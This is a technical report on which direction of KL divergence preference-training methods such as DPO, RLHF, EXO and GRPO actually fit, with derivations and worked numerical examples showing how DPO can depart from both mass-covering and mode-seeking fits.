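# Forward and reverse KL in direct preference optimization, and methods that fit the reward-tilted distribution exactly

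## The target of preference training and the two directions of KL divergence

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers start from a model that can already answer questions, collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people (or another model) which answer in each pair is better, and adjust the model so that it gives more answers like the better ones. The established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a second model to score answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, which trains the language model directly on the pairs with a single loss function.

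RLHF and DPO have the same target, a probability distribution over answers that is determined by the original model and the scores. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent that distribution, either method would reach it. In practice, models learn a different distribution, which depends on how the loss weighs different kinds of error. Some researchers hold that DPO spreads probability over everything the target distribution covers, while others hold that it concentrates probability on only part of it. Several groups have proposed losses meant to fit the target more directly. Researchers describe this dispute in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, whose value depends on which of the two comes first.

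### Policy, reward and pairwise preferences

A language model writes a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives each token a probability. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The model being trained is the *policy*, written π(y|x). The *reference model*, π₀(y|x), is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, usually one already trained on examples of good answers. A *reward* r(x, y) is a score for how well y answers x.

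Nobody observes the reward. What developers have is comparisons: a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The usual bridge from comparisons to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. Under it, the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. A reward gap of 1 means that the better response wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Only the gap counts. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes, adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, and the DPO derivation below depends on this. To fit a reward model, RLHF minimises −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over the dataset, which is ordinary maximum likelihood.

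The model is an approximation because it treats all disagreement between judges as noise around one shared reward. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that annotators in two prominent RLHF studies agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time, which makes it doubtful that a single true reward exists. The rest of the derivation takes the reward as given.

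### The regularised objective and its optimum

If the rewards are known, a policy that maximises only expected reward puts all its probability on the best response to each prompt, or on the few that tie for best. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse comes from the objective, not from a faulty reward or poor exploration. It would happen even with a perfect reward, because nothing in the objective favours preserving the original model's range of responses.

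RLHF therefore adds a penalty for distance from the reference model. For two distributions P and Q, the KL divergence is

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

the average, over responses drawn from P, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The regularised objective for a prompt x is then

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π || π₀), with y drawn from π.

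The number β sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model. Three lines of algebra give the optimum:

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

= −β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / ( π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) )

= −β KL(π || p) + β log Z(x).

The first line writes out the penalty. The second moves the reward inside the logarithm, using r = β log exp(r/β). At that point the policy stands over something that looks like a distribution but does not add up to one, and the third line repairs this by dividing by the *partition function*,

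Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

which leaves the properly normalised distribution

p(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Since Z(x) does not depend on the policy, maximising J is the same as minimising KL(π || p). That divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at π = p, so p is the one best policy, provided that Z(x) is finite. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a compact proof. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) calls p the "exponential tilt". This report calls it the *tilted distribution*, or the target. It is the reference model with every response reweighted by its exponentiated reward.

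This argument contains two KL divergences that are easy to confuse. The penalty in the objective measures the policy's distance from the reference model, while the divergence in the last line measures the policy's distance from the target. The disputes over DPO concern the second divergence.

The target p is easy to write down but hard to use, because Z(x) sums over far too many possible responses to enumerate and there is no way to sample from p directly. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and the target as the posterior. This interpretation separates choosing a target from approximating it. Training can fail because a bad reward gives the wrong target, or because the approximation is poor even though the target is good. The direction of the KL divergence affects only the approximation,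 so changing it can't correct a bad reward.

### A three-response example

For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model assigns each a probability of 1/3. Their rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Exponentiated reward | Target probability | Log-ratio of target to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
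| A | 0.333 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −0.309 |
| B | 0.333 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.691 |
| C | 0.333 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −1.309 |

The exponentiated rewards add up to 11.107. The partition function is a third of that, 3.702, and its logarithm is 1.309, which is also the maximum value of J by the last line of the derivation. The target gives B the highest probability but still gives some to the others, including 9% to C, the worst response.

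Leaving the policy at the reference model gives J = 1, the average reward with no penalty. Putting all the probability on B gives the full reward of 2 minus a penalty of log 3, about 1.099, so J is about 0.901. In this case, complete collapse scores lower than no training.

The target changes with β. At β = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.117, 0.867 and 0.016, and at β = 5 they are 0.329, 0.402 and 0.269, which is not far from uniform. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert explains that in practice the policy barely moves when β is large and can over-optimise when β is small.

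### From the target to the DPO loss

RLHF approaches the target by sampling from the policy, scoring the samples and nudging the policy towards the better ones. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round the sampling by running the formula for the target backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( p(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The partition function is still there, and still impossible to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both. In the subtraction it cancels. The probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ then depends only on the target and the reference model. Putting the trainable policy π where the unknown target p stood, and maximising the likelihood of the recorded preferences, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

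−log σ( β log( π(preferred|x) / π₀(preferred|x) ) − β log( π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x) ) ).

A response's *log-ratio* is the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and β times the log-ratio is DPO's *implicit reward*. The last column of the table shows why the implicit reward can replace the real one. The target's log-ratios are the rewards 1, 2 and 0, each lowered by 1.309, so the gaps between responses and the preference probabilities are unchanged. B beats A with probability σ(1), about 0.731, under either set of numbers. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, every such family of rewards has a member of the form β log(π/π₀), so the policy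 can serve as the reward model without loss of generality.

The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. It weights each pair by σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of preferred), which is near one when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward than the preferred one and near zero when it has a much lower one. In the 2023 experiments, training without this weight could make the model degenerate.

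The derivation takes a formula that holds for the target, p, and substitutes the current policy for p. It never minimises a divergence between the two. If the policy can equal p, and the data are plentiful enough and follow the Bradley–Terry model, the substitution is harmless because the likelihood is highest at p. If the policy cannot equal p, the derivation leaves open which policy minimises the loss. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that it is a forward-KL fit.

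The DPO paper gave early evidence that methods with the same target can produce different results. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, a small model by later standards, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. At every distance from the reference model, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO, the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, even when PPO trained on the true reward. The two methods had the same objective, so the gap must have come from how they optimized it. According to Lambert, later comparisons have tended to find reinforcement learning slightly better, which is also hard to explain by the target alone.

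### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, so there are two ways to measure how much a policy differs from its target. A *forward-KL fit* minimises KL(p || π), where p is the target and π is the policy. A *reverse-KL fit* minimises KL(π || p). By the derivation above, optimising the RLHF objective is a reverse-KL fit.

The order of the two distributions decides which responses enter the average. Forward KL averages over responses drawn from the target. If a response has some probability under the target and its probability under the policy shrinks towards zero, the log of the ratio between them grows without limit. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, describes this as an infinite penalty that forces the policy to cover the target. Reverse KL averages over responses drawn from the policy, so a response that the policy never produces contributes nothing,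 however probable it is under the target. But it heavily penalises a policy that puts probability on responses that are nearly impossible under the target.

In the example with three responses, a policy could drop C and keep A and B in their proper proportions, at 0.269 and 0.731. It would then never give a response that the target gives one time in eleven. Its reverse KL to the target would be only 0.094, but its forward KL would be infinite.

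The usual labels for these tendencies are *mass-covering* for forward KL and *mode-seeking* for reverse KL, where a mode is a peak of a distribution. They come from a standard example of fitting a curve with one peak to a target with two. Suppose the target is a mixture of two bell curves of standard deviation 1, one centred at −4 with 40% of the probability and the other at +4 with 60%, and the fit is a single bell curve of any centre and width. The best forward-KL fit has the same mean and variance as the target, so it is centred at 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 4. It covers both peaks, but its highest point is between them, where the target's density is more than a hundred times lower than at the larger peak. The best reverse-KL fit lies almost exactly on the larger peak and leaves out the smaller one.

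Each curve fits poorly by the other's measure. The wide curve has a forward KL of about 0.72 and a reverse KL of about 2.1, while the narrow curve has a forward KL of about 12.1 and a reverse KL of about 0.51. A narrow curve on the smaller peak is also a local optimum of reverse KL, with a value of about 0.92. A gradual optimiser that starts nearby will stay there, so a "mode-seeking" fit does not always find the best mode.

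The two-peak picture is older than preference training. In work on approximate inference, Minka's *Divergence measures and message passing* (2005) called the two directions "exclusive" and "inclusive" and treated choosing between them as choosing what kind of solution to get. Which kind is better depends on the use. Ji and colleagues draw the same picture and prefer the narrow fit because a policy should produce responses that have high probability under the target, not ones from the valley. According to *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), forward KL keeps more diversity but often leaves noticeable probability on low-reward responses, while reverse KL is more precise but loses variety.

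### When the direction matters

Both divergences are zero when the policy equals the target and positive everywhere else. If some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the target exactly, that setting is optimal under either direction, and the choice between them affects at most the path that training takes. The choice also matters little when the match is close. By Pinsker's inequality, if the forward KL is δ, no response's probability is off by more than √(δ/2). The same bound holds for reverse KL, so a policy whose reverse KL is close to zero cannot have lost a large mode, although *TMPO* presents the bound as a guarantee of diversity specific to forward KL.

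The direction of the KL divergence starts to matter under *misspecification*, when no setting of the parameters reproduces the target. There is reason to expect this of language models, because they normalise their probabilities at every token, whereas the target comes from scoring whole responses and normalising once. Ji and colleagues make this argument and cite a 2021 proof by Lin and colleagues, based on computational complexity, that token-by-token models cannot capture every distribution defined by scoring whole responses. The proof does not show how far a large model falls short of the targets that preference training actually produces, and the practical importance of the direction depends on the size of that gap.

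When rewards only mark an answer right or wrong, the natural target is the reference model restricted to correct answers, which gives wrong answers zero probability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reverse KL to this target is unusable, because a language model gives every response some nonzero probability, which makes the divergence infinite. Training with a penalty for moving away from the reference model aims at a softened target instead, and the paper attributes the loss of variety that follows under misspecification to the reverse-KL form of the objective. A forward-KL objective could avoid this loss, though the paper suggests this only as a possibility in principle.

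The picture of fitting one curve to two peaks can also mislead, because a language model's distribution has many peaks. Lambert reports that experiments by Chen and colleagues in 2025 found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which is a forward-KL fit to a fixed set of example answers, even though mass-covering training might be expected to preserve more of what a model already knows. The proposed explanation is that a policy with several peaks can move one towards high reward and leave the others in place, while a forward-KL fit to new data draws probability away from the old peaks. The experiments also changed where the training responses came from, so they do not isolate the effect of the direction of the divergence.

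How much the direction matters depends on how bad the misfit is. As a mild case, suppose that the policy in the three-response example cannot tell A from C and must give them equal probability. It then cannot match the target, which gives them 0.245 and 0.090. The best forward-KL fit gives A and C the average of their target probabilities, 0.167 each, and leaves B at 0.665. The best reverse-KL fit uses their geometric mean, which is smaller, and after renormalising gives A and C 0.154 each and B 0.691. The reverse-KL fit puts more probability on the high-reward response and the forward-KL fit leaves more on the worst one, which is consistent with their labels, but the two differ by less than 0.002 on the regularised objective.

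## Three different things called "forward KL" in preference training

The forward-KL and reverse-KL fits compared so far approximate one fixed target. Papers on preference training also use "forward KL" and "reverse KL" for the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model, and for a comparison between two lists of probabilities over a few sampled responses. Reversing the penalty changes the target, while reversing either of the other two changes only how training approximates a fixed target.

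In all three places, a KL divergence can be called forward when the distribution of interest is the first argument and the trained distribution is the second. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) uses this rule, and Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, likewise puts the fixed distribution first.

| Where the divergence sits | Fixed distribution | Trained distribution | Effect of reversing it |
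|---|---|---|---|
| Regulariser | Reference model | Policy | A different target |
| Fit | Tilted distribution | Policy | Same target, different approximation |
| Candidate set | Probabilities computed from rewards of K responses | Probabilities computed from the policy's log-ratios on them | Same target, different approximation |

### Regulariser, fit and candidate set

The *regulariser* is the penalty β KL(π || π₀) in the RLHF objective, and the *fit* is the divergence between the policy and the tilted distribution. In ordinary RLHF both are reverse KLs.

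The KL direction used to define the target and the one used to fit it are separate choices. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defines its target with reverse-KL penalties and then approximates it with a forward-KL fit. Each round of training samples responses from the current policy and trains on them as in supervised fine-tuning. A response gets more weight if it scored above the policy's average, and if the reference model assigns it a higher probability than the current policy does. *FERPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, also derives its target under a reverse-KL penalty and then fits it by forward KL.

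A *candidate set* is a handful of responses to one prompt, usually sampled from the reference model. Because nobody can sum over all responses, some losses compare the policy with the rewards on these K responses alone. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *f-PO*, use the two distributions

w(i) = exp r(x, yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp r(x, yⱼ) and v(i) = exp s(x, yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(x, yⱼ),

where s is DPO's implicit reward, β times the log-ratio. The loss is a divergence between w and v. EXO, the method of Ji and colleagues, uses the reverse KL here. In either direction the divergence is zero exactly when the implicit rewards match the real ones up to a constant, and a policy that achieves this on every candidate set is the tilted distribution.

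Han and colleagues prove that as K grows, the loss approaches a divergence over all responses. When β = 1, this is the divergence between the policy and the target. For other values of β, both are first mixed with the reference model, so the policy is replaced by the renormalised π^β π₀^(1−β).

With few candidates, the comparison can miss large errors. In the three-response example, the target probabilities of A, B and C were 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. If the candidates are only B and C, their target probabilities renormalize to 0.881 and 0.119. A policy that gives A 90% and splits the other 10% between B and C in that proportion has zero loss on this set under both forward and reverse KL.

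### The target under a forward-KL regulariser

Suppose the penalty is β KL(π₀ || π) instead. For one prompt, the part of the objective that depends on the policy is

Σ π(y) r(y) + β Σ π₀(y) log π(y).

To maximise this while keeping the probabilities summing to one, introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) + β π₀(y)/π(y) − λ = 0, so π(y) = β π₀(y) / (λ − r(y)).

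All the probabilities are positive only if λ is above the highest reward. As λ rises from there, their sum falls steadily from infinity towards zero, so exactly one value of λ makes the sum equal one. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give this formula and credit the analysis to a 2020 paper by Grill and colleagues, who find λ by binary search.

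For two responses that are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards 1 and 0, the formula gives the worse one probability (1 + β − √(1 + β²))/2. The exponential tilt gives it 1/(1 + e^(1/β)). *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives both results for any split of the reference model's probability between right and wrong answers.

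| β | Worse response, reverse-KL regulariser (exponential tilt) | Worse response, forward-KL regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.191 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.005 |

At β = 0.1, the forward-KL regulariser leaves the worse response about a thousand times as much probability as the reverse-KL regulariser does. Both results are exact optima for a policy that can represent any distribution, so the gap doesn't come from poor approximation. Fitting such a policy to the tilted distribution would give the worse response a probability of 0.000045, whether the fit used forward or reverse KL.

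A forward-KL regulariser does not guarantee variety, though. Because λ is above the highest reward, a response whose reward is Δ below the best has probability at most βπ₀(y)/Δ, which goes to zero as β does. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a similar result for groups of related solutions. Under a fixed KL penalty, nearly all the probability goes to the best group when the reward gap is large enough relative to β. Responses with equal rewards also keep their reference proportions under both regularisers, so neither evens out a reference model's strong preference for one of several equally good answers.

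Nor does a forward-KL regulariser turn training into a forward-KL fit. Let π* be the new optimum and u(y) = π(y)/π*(y). Substituting the formula for π* into the objective shows that a policy falls short of the maximum by

β Σ π₀(y) (u(y) − 1 − log u(y)).

This is zero only at π = π*, but it is not a KL divergence between π and π* in either direction. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) therefore warn against applying intuitions about KL as a fitting objective to KL as a regulariser. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues had already extended DPO to forward-KL and other regularisers, which changes DPO's target.

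In experiments, the choice of regulariser affects results, but neither direction is always better. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat. It scaled the mathematics scores so that 100 was the level before chat training and 0 the level after chat training with no penalty. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 73 on this scale with forward KL and 26 with reverse KL, while its chat scores were similar. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for learning mathematics with a model of the same size. It suggests that forward KL keeps the policy more random than is useful for the task, which fits the table above. The table also shows that the two penalties differ in strength at the same β, so part of the difference in such comparisons may come from strength rather than direction.

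### The penalty in GRPO

Some developers have used a forward-KL regulariser without intending to. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group. It also has a penalty meant to estimate KL(π || π₀), which for each sampled response is

π₀(y)/π(y) − log( π₀(y)/π(y) ) − 1.

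Averaged over responses drawn from the policy, this expression equals KL(π || π₀). But training uses its gradient, and common implementations compute that gradient with the sampled responses held fixed, ignoring that changing the policy also changes which responses it samples. The gradient of the logarithm then averages to zero, and the gradient of the ratio averages to −Σ π₀(y) ∇log π(y), which is the gradient of KL(π₀ || π).

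In small problems where they could compute every probability, Tang and Munos confirmed that the policy converged to βπ₀/(λ − r), not to the exponential tilt. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, reach the same conclusion by solving for the policies that GRPO leaves unchanged. For two answers, groups of two and noiseless rewards, their solution matches the formula behind the table. They cite 0.04 as the default β in Hugging Face's TRL training library. At that value, if the reference model is evenly split, the worse answer keeps about 2% of the probability, whereas the exponential tilt would leave it about one chance in 70 billion.

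The formula is only a guide for real language models. Tang and Munos point out that implementations usually apply the penalty token by token to the text the policy has written so far, which does not give the gradient of any divergence over whole responses.

### Why the directions agree near the target

When the policy is close to the target, the two directions of a fit agree to second order. Write the policy as π(y) = p(y) + ε(y), where the errors ε(y) sum to zero because both distributions sum to one. Expanding the logarithms, the first-order terms cancel and both directions begin with the same second-order term:

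KL(p || π) ≈ KL(π || p) ≈ ½ Σ ε(y)²/p(y).

Forward and reverse KL first differ in the third-order terms, where forward KL minus reverse KL is −(1/6) Σ ε(y)³/p(y)². Their gradients also agree to leading order, so near the target both fits push the policy in nearly the same direction. Amos uses this expansion to explain why rounding errors can swamp the divergence, since the first-order terms that cancel can be much larger than the divergence.

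In the three-response example, moving 0.01 of probability from B to C gives a forward KL of 0.00059 and a reverse KL of 0.00061. Moving 0.08 from C to B, which nearly eliminates C, gives a forward KL of 0.122, almost twice the reverse KL of 0.063.

The approximation holds only when each error is small relative to that response's probability. Suppose the target gives one response a probability of 0.0001, the policy gives it 0.01, and the other responses keep their proportions. The forward KL is 0.0095 and the reverse KL is 0.036. Both are small, but they differ almost fourfold, so the direction can matter for rare responses even when the overall fit looks good.

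The same algebra applies to candidate sets, with w in place of the target. It also explains the first row of the table, where β is large, so the policy stays close to the reference model and the two regularisers have almost the same optimum.

### Mixed and reversed names

Some papers attribute the properties of a fit to a regulariser. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) starts from the reverse-KL penalty in DPO's derivation, observes that it depends only on responses the policy can produce, and concludes that fitting with it is mode-seeking. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also calls the reverse-KL regulariser mode-seeking. The label describes how the penalty alone would pull the policy towards the reference model. But the trained policy is supposed to match the tilted distribution, and how well it covers that distribution depends on the fit.

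*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mixes all three in a passage on DPO's "KL direction problem". It says DPO comes from a reverse-KL constraint but ends up optimising a forward KL "in the reward space", which it calls the wrong direction. These don't conflict, because the constraint is the regulariser and the forward KL is a comparison over pairs of responses. The guide's approximate formula for EXO is the DPO loss with the policy and reference model swapped, so minimising it would teach the policy to favour the rejected response.

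Other papers swap the names. Tang and Munos call KL(π₀ || π) the reverse KL, as do Vojnovic and Yun, because they treat the usual RLHF penalty as the ordinary direction. He et al. call penalties of the form KL(π || π₀) forward. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2025) uses the usual names but describes forward KL as "zero-forcing", a term that normally refers to reverse KL.

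In the reversal that matters most for the dispute over DPO, Ji and colleagues classify DPO as forward KL and EXO as reverse KL, while Han and colleagues do the opposite. They agree on the mathematics. The labels differ because Han and colleagues write the policy first when they define their divergences, which they note in a footnote is not the conventional order. Their reverse KL for DPO averages over the target and has the target's probabilities in the numerator of the ratio, so it is the same quantity that Ji and colleagues call forward KL.

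## The argument that DPO is a forward-KL fit

The argument that DPO is a forward-KL fit comes from Ji and colleagues. They generalise DPO from a pair of responses to a set of K responses sampled from the reference model, and replace the single preference label for each pair with soft labels computed from rewards. They prove that as K goes to infinity, the gradient of this loss approaches the gradient of KL(target || policy). Since a language model probably can't reproduce the target exactly, they conclude that DPO produces a mass-covering fit, which they call *mean-seeking*.

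The theorem holds for the generalised loss. Ordinary DPO compares two responses at a time (K = 2), and its loss can have a different minimum.

### From pairs to many responses

Write ρ(y) = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) for the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. For K sampled responses to one prompt, the generalised loss is

−Σᵢ w(i) log v(i), with w(i) = exp(r(x, yᵢ)/β) / Σⱼ exp(r(x, yⱼ)/β) and v(i) = ρ(yᵢ) / Σⱼ ρ(yⱼ).

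The weights w(i) are soft labels that sum to 1 and are set by the responses' rewards. The loss is a cross-entropy, so it equals KL(w || v) plus a term that does not depend on the policy. With K = 2 and labels of 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the rejected one, it becomes the DPO loss, except for the placement of β.

The proof replaces the two sums over samples with averages over the reference model:

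1. The average of ρ over responses drawn from π₀ tends to Σ π₀(y)ρ(y) = Σ π(y) = 1, so the sum in the denominator of v(i) is close to K.
2. The average of exp(r/β) tends to the partition function Z(x), so the sum in the denominator of w(i) is close to K·Z(x).
3. With these values, the loss tends to −Σ π₀(y) (exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)) log ρ(y) + log K. The factor in front of log ρ(y) is the target p(y), so this equals −Σ p(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + log K, which is KL(p || π) − KL(p || π₀) + log K.

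Only the first term of the last expression depends on the policy, so the gradient of that term is the gradient of the whole loss. The result holds for any policy, including one that cannot match the target. The theorem needs this generality to be useful for studying misspecification, because every loss discussed so far is minimized by the target when the policy is flexible enough.

The limit depends on K being large enough for the samples to include the responses that are likely under the target. If most of the target's probability is on a response that the reference model generates once in a thousand attempts, fewer than one in a hundred sets of eight samples will contain it.

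The argument also depends on where the responses come from. Developers often train on responses written by other models. If the responses come from a distribution μ instead of π₀, the same calculation gives a forward KL between two altered distributions, the target and the policy each multiplied by μ/π₀ and renormalised. Errors then count for more on responses that are more likely under μ than under π₀. Ji and colleagues try to bring π₀ closer to μ by first fine-tuning the reference model on text from the same domain, or on the preferred responses themselves.

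The limit also depends on where β appears. DPO multiplies the log-ratio by β and doesn't scale the rewards, which gives a forward KL from the target at β = 1 to the mixture π^β π₀^(1−β) from the previous section. The other version divides the rewards by β. The two have the same minimum if the policy can represent the target, but their minima can differ if it can't. The theorem covers both versions, but the discussion of mean-seeking behaviour uses the second.

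### What the pairwise loss minimises

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analyse the pairwise loss directly, without taking K to infinity. They assume unlimited data from judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let q = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) be the true probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂, and let q_π be the same expression with DPO's implicit rewards in place of the real ones. The average DPO loss on this pair is

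−q log q_π − (1 − q) log(1 − q_π) = KL(q || q_π) + H(q).

Here KL(q || q_π) compares two coin flips, one with probability q of heads and the other with probability q_π, and H(q) is the entropy of the first, which training cannot change. If the dataset contains n(y₁, y₂) comparisons of each pair, DPO minimises

Σ n(y₁, y₂) KL(q || q_π), summed over pairs.

Gopalan and colleagues call this a reverse-KL projection, but the true probability is the first argument, so by the usual convention it is a forward KL. In this sense DPO is a forward-KL fit, as is every maximum-likelihood method. But the distributions here are over judges' verdicts on pairs of responses. A small error in the verdict probabilities can accompany a large error in the response probabilities, and vice versa.

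The formula also shows that DPO's answer differs from that of the generalised loss because DPO compares responses two at a time, together with the choice of pairs. Hard labels don't contribute to the difference, because the average of many hard verdicts on a pair is the soft label. Most datasets have only one verdict per pair, which causes a separate problem, discussed in the next section.

A list of rewards for m responses is a point in m-dimensional space. The implicit rewards that a policy can express form a surface in that space, with at most as many dimensions as the policy has parameters. DPO searches for the point on the surface closest to the true rewards. If the true rewards lie on the surface, DPO finds them whatever the comparison counts are, as long as the comparisons link all the responses. Otherwise, the comparison counts determine which point is closest, and different datasets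 built from the same rewards lead to different policies.

### The three-response example under each loss

The example with three responses from the first section makes the difference concrete. Responses A, B and C have rewards 1, 2 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of 1/3, and β = 1. Suppose the policy has a single parameter φ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to

(e^(−φ), e^φ, 1).

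At φ = 0 this is the reference model. Raising φ moves probability from A to B, and C's probability always lies between theirs. The target gives C the lowest probability of the three, 0.090, so no value of φ reproduces the target. Gopalan and colleagues use the same example with the sign of the parameter reversed.

| Fit | φ | A | B | C | Average reward | KL(target \|\| policy) | KL(policy \|\| target) |
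|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | – | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 1.575 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference model | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.266 | 0.309 |
| Forward KL | 0.678 | 0.146 | 0.566 | 0.288 | 1.279 | 0.129 | 0.167 |
| Reverse KL | 0.995 | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 1.418 | 0.154 | 0.155 |
| DPO, equal pair counts | 0.426 | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 1.167 | 0.147 | 0.200 |
| Generalised loss, K = 4 | 0.567 | 0.170 | 0.530 | 0.300 | 1.229 | 0.132 | 0.179 |
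| DPO, almost all comparisons A against C | −1 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.845 | 0.996 | 0.730 |

The forward-KL fit matches the target's mean, which for this policy means reproducing the target's gap of 0.42 between the probabilities of B and A. The reverse-KL fit puts more probability on B. DPO with equal pair counts matches neither fit. It stays closer to the reference model than the forward-KL fit does and gets less reward.

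Each pair has a different best value of φ. Matching how often judges prefer B to A requires φ = 0.5, and matching how often they prefer B to C requires φ = 2. Judges also prefer A to C, but this policy can rank A above C only if φ is negative, which lowers B, and the best value for that pair alone is −1. The φ that DPO fits is a compromise between the three, weighted by the counts.

A developer who sampled both responses in each pair from this reference model would get equal counts. The equal-count fit therefore meets the theorem's assumptions about sampling and soft labels, and the gap between 0.426 and 0.678 comes entirely from K being 2. Raising K to 4 closes a little over half of the gap.

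With other comparison counts, DPO's minimum can fall at almost any φ between −1 and 2. If the dataset compares B with C about 2.4 times as often as each of the other pairs, the minimum coincides with the forward-KL fit. If it compares them about five times as often, the minimum coincides with the reverse-KL fit. If nearly all the comparisons are between B and C, φ approaches 2 and B gets 87% of the probability, more than under reverse KL. In this example, DPO can look mass-covering or mode-seeking depending on how often the developer collected comparisons of each pair.

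DPO training can also make the model worse. Once comparisons of A with C outnumber each of the other pairs by more than about 3.65 to 1, φ turns negative, and training raises A, the second-best response, at the expense of B, the best. If almost all the comparisons are of A with C, the average reward falls from 1 to 0.845. Gopalan and colleagues call this preference reversal. It happens even with unlimited clean data, exact minimisation of the loss, and a reference model that covers every response equally, so the usual explanations (noise, poor optimisation, missing coverage) don't apply. Exact optimisation of the RLHF objective with the true reward could not lower the average reward, because the model can always stay at the reference, and any move away from it must raise the average reward by at least as much as the KL penalty.

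At β = 10, DPO's error has almost nothing to do with the direction of a KL divergence over responses. Only the product βφ enters the DPO loss, so DPO with equal counts gives φ = 0.0426 at that β. The forward-KL fit gives 0.0524 and the reverse-KL fit gives 0.0526. These two fits nearly agree, as they should when the target is close to the reference model, but DPO still moves about 19% less far than either.

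When β multiplies the log-ratio, as it does in DPO, even the theorem's limit differs from a forward-KL fit to the target at small β. With β = 0.1, C has a probability of about 0.0011 in the limit and about 0.00009 under a direct forward-KL fit.

The example shows that the pairwise loss can depart from both KL fits. Because its policy has only one parameter, the example doesn't show how large the departure would be for a language model with billions of parameters.

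### The density-ratio plot

Ji and colleagues also offer experimental evidence from the film-review task in the DPO paper. The true reward is known for this task, so they could calculate the target's relative probabilities for any set of responses. For a test prompt about a "Fox spectacle", they sampled 256 continuations from the reference model and estimated how much more or less probable each one was under the target, the DPO policy and a policy trained with EXO, their own reverse-KL method. They plotted these ratios against the continuations' log-probability under the reference model.

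The EXO curve followed the target closely for continuations that the reference model often generates. The DPO curve was too high for continuations that the reference model rarely generates, and it matched the target's peaks less well. Plots for other test prompts showed the same pattern. The paper attributes the difference to the mean-seeking tendency of forward KL.

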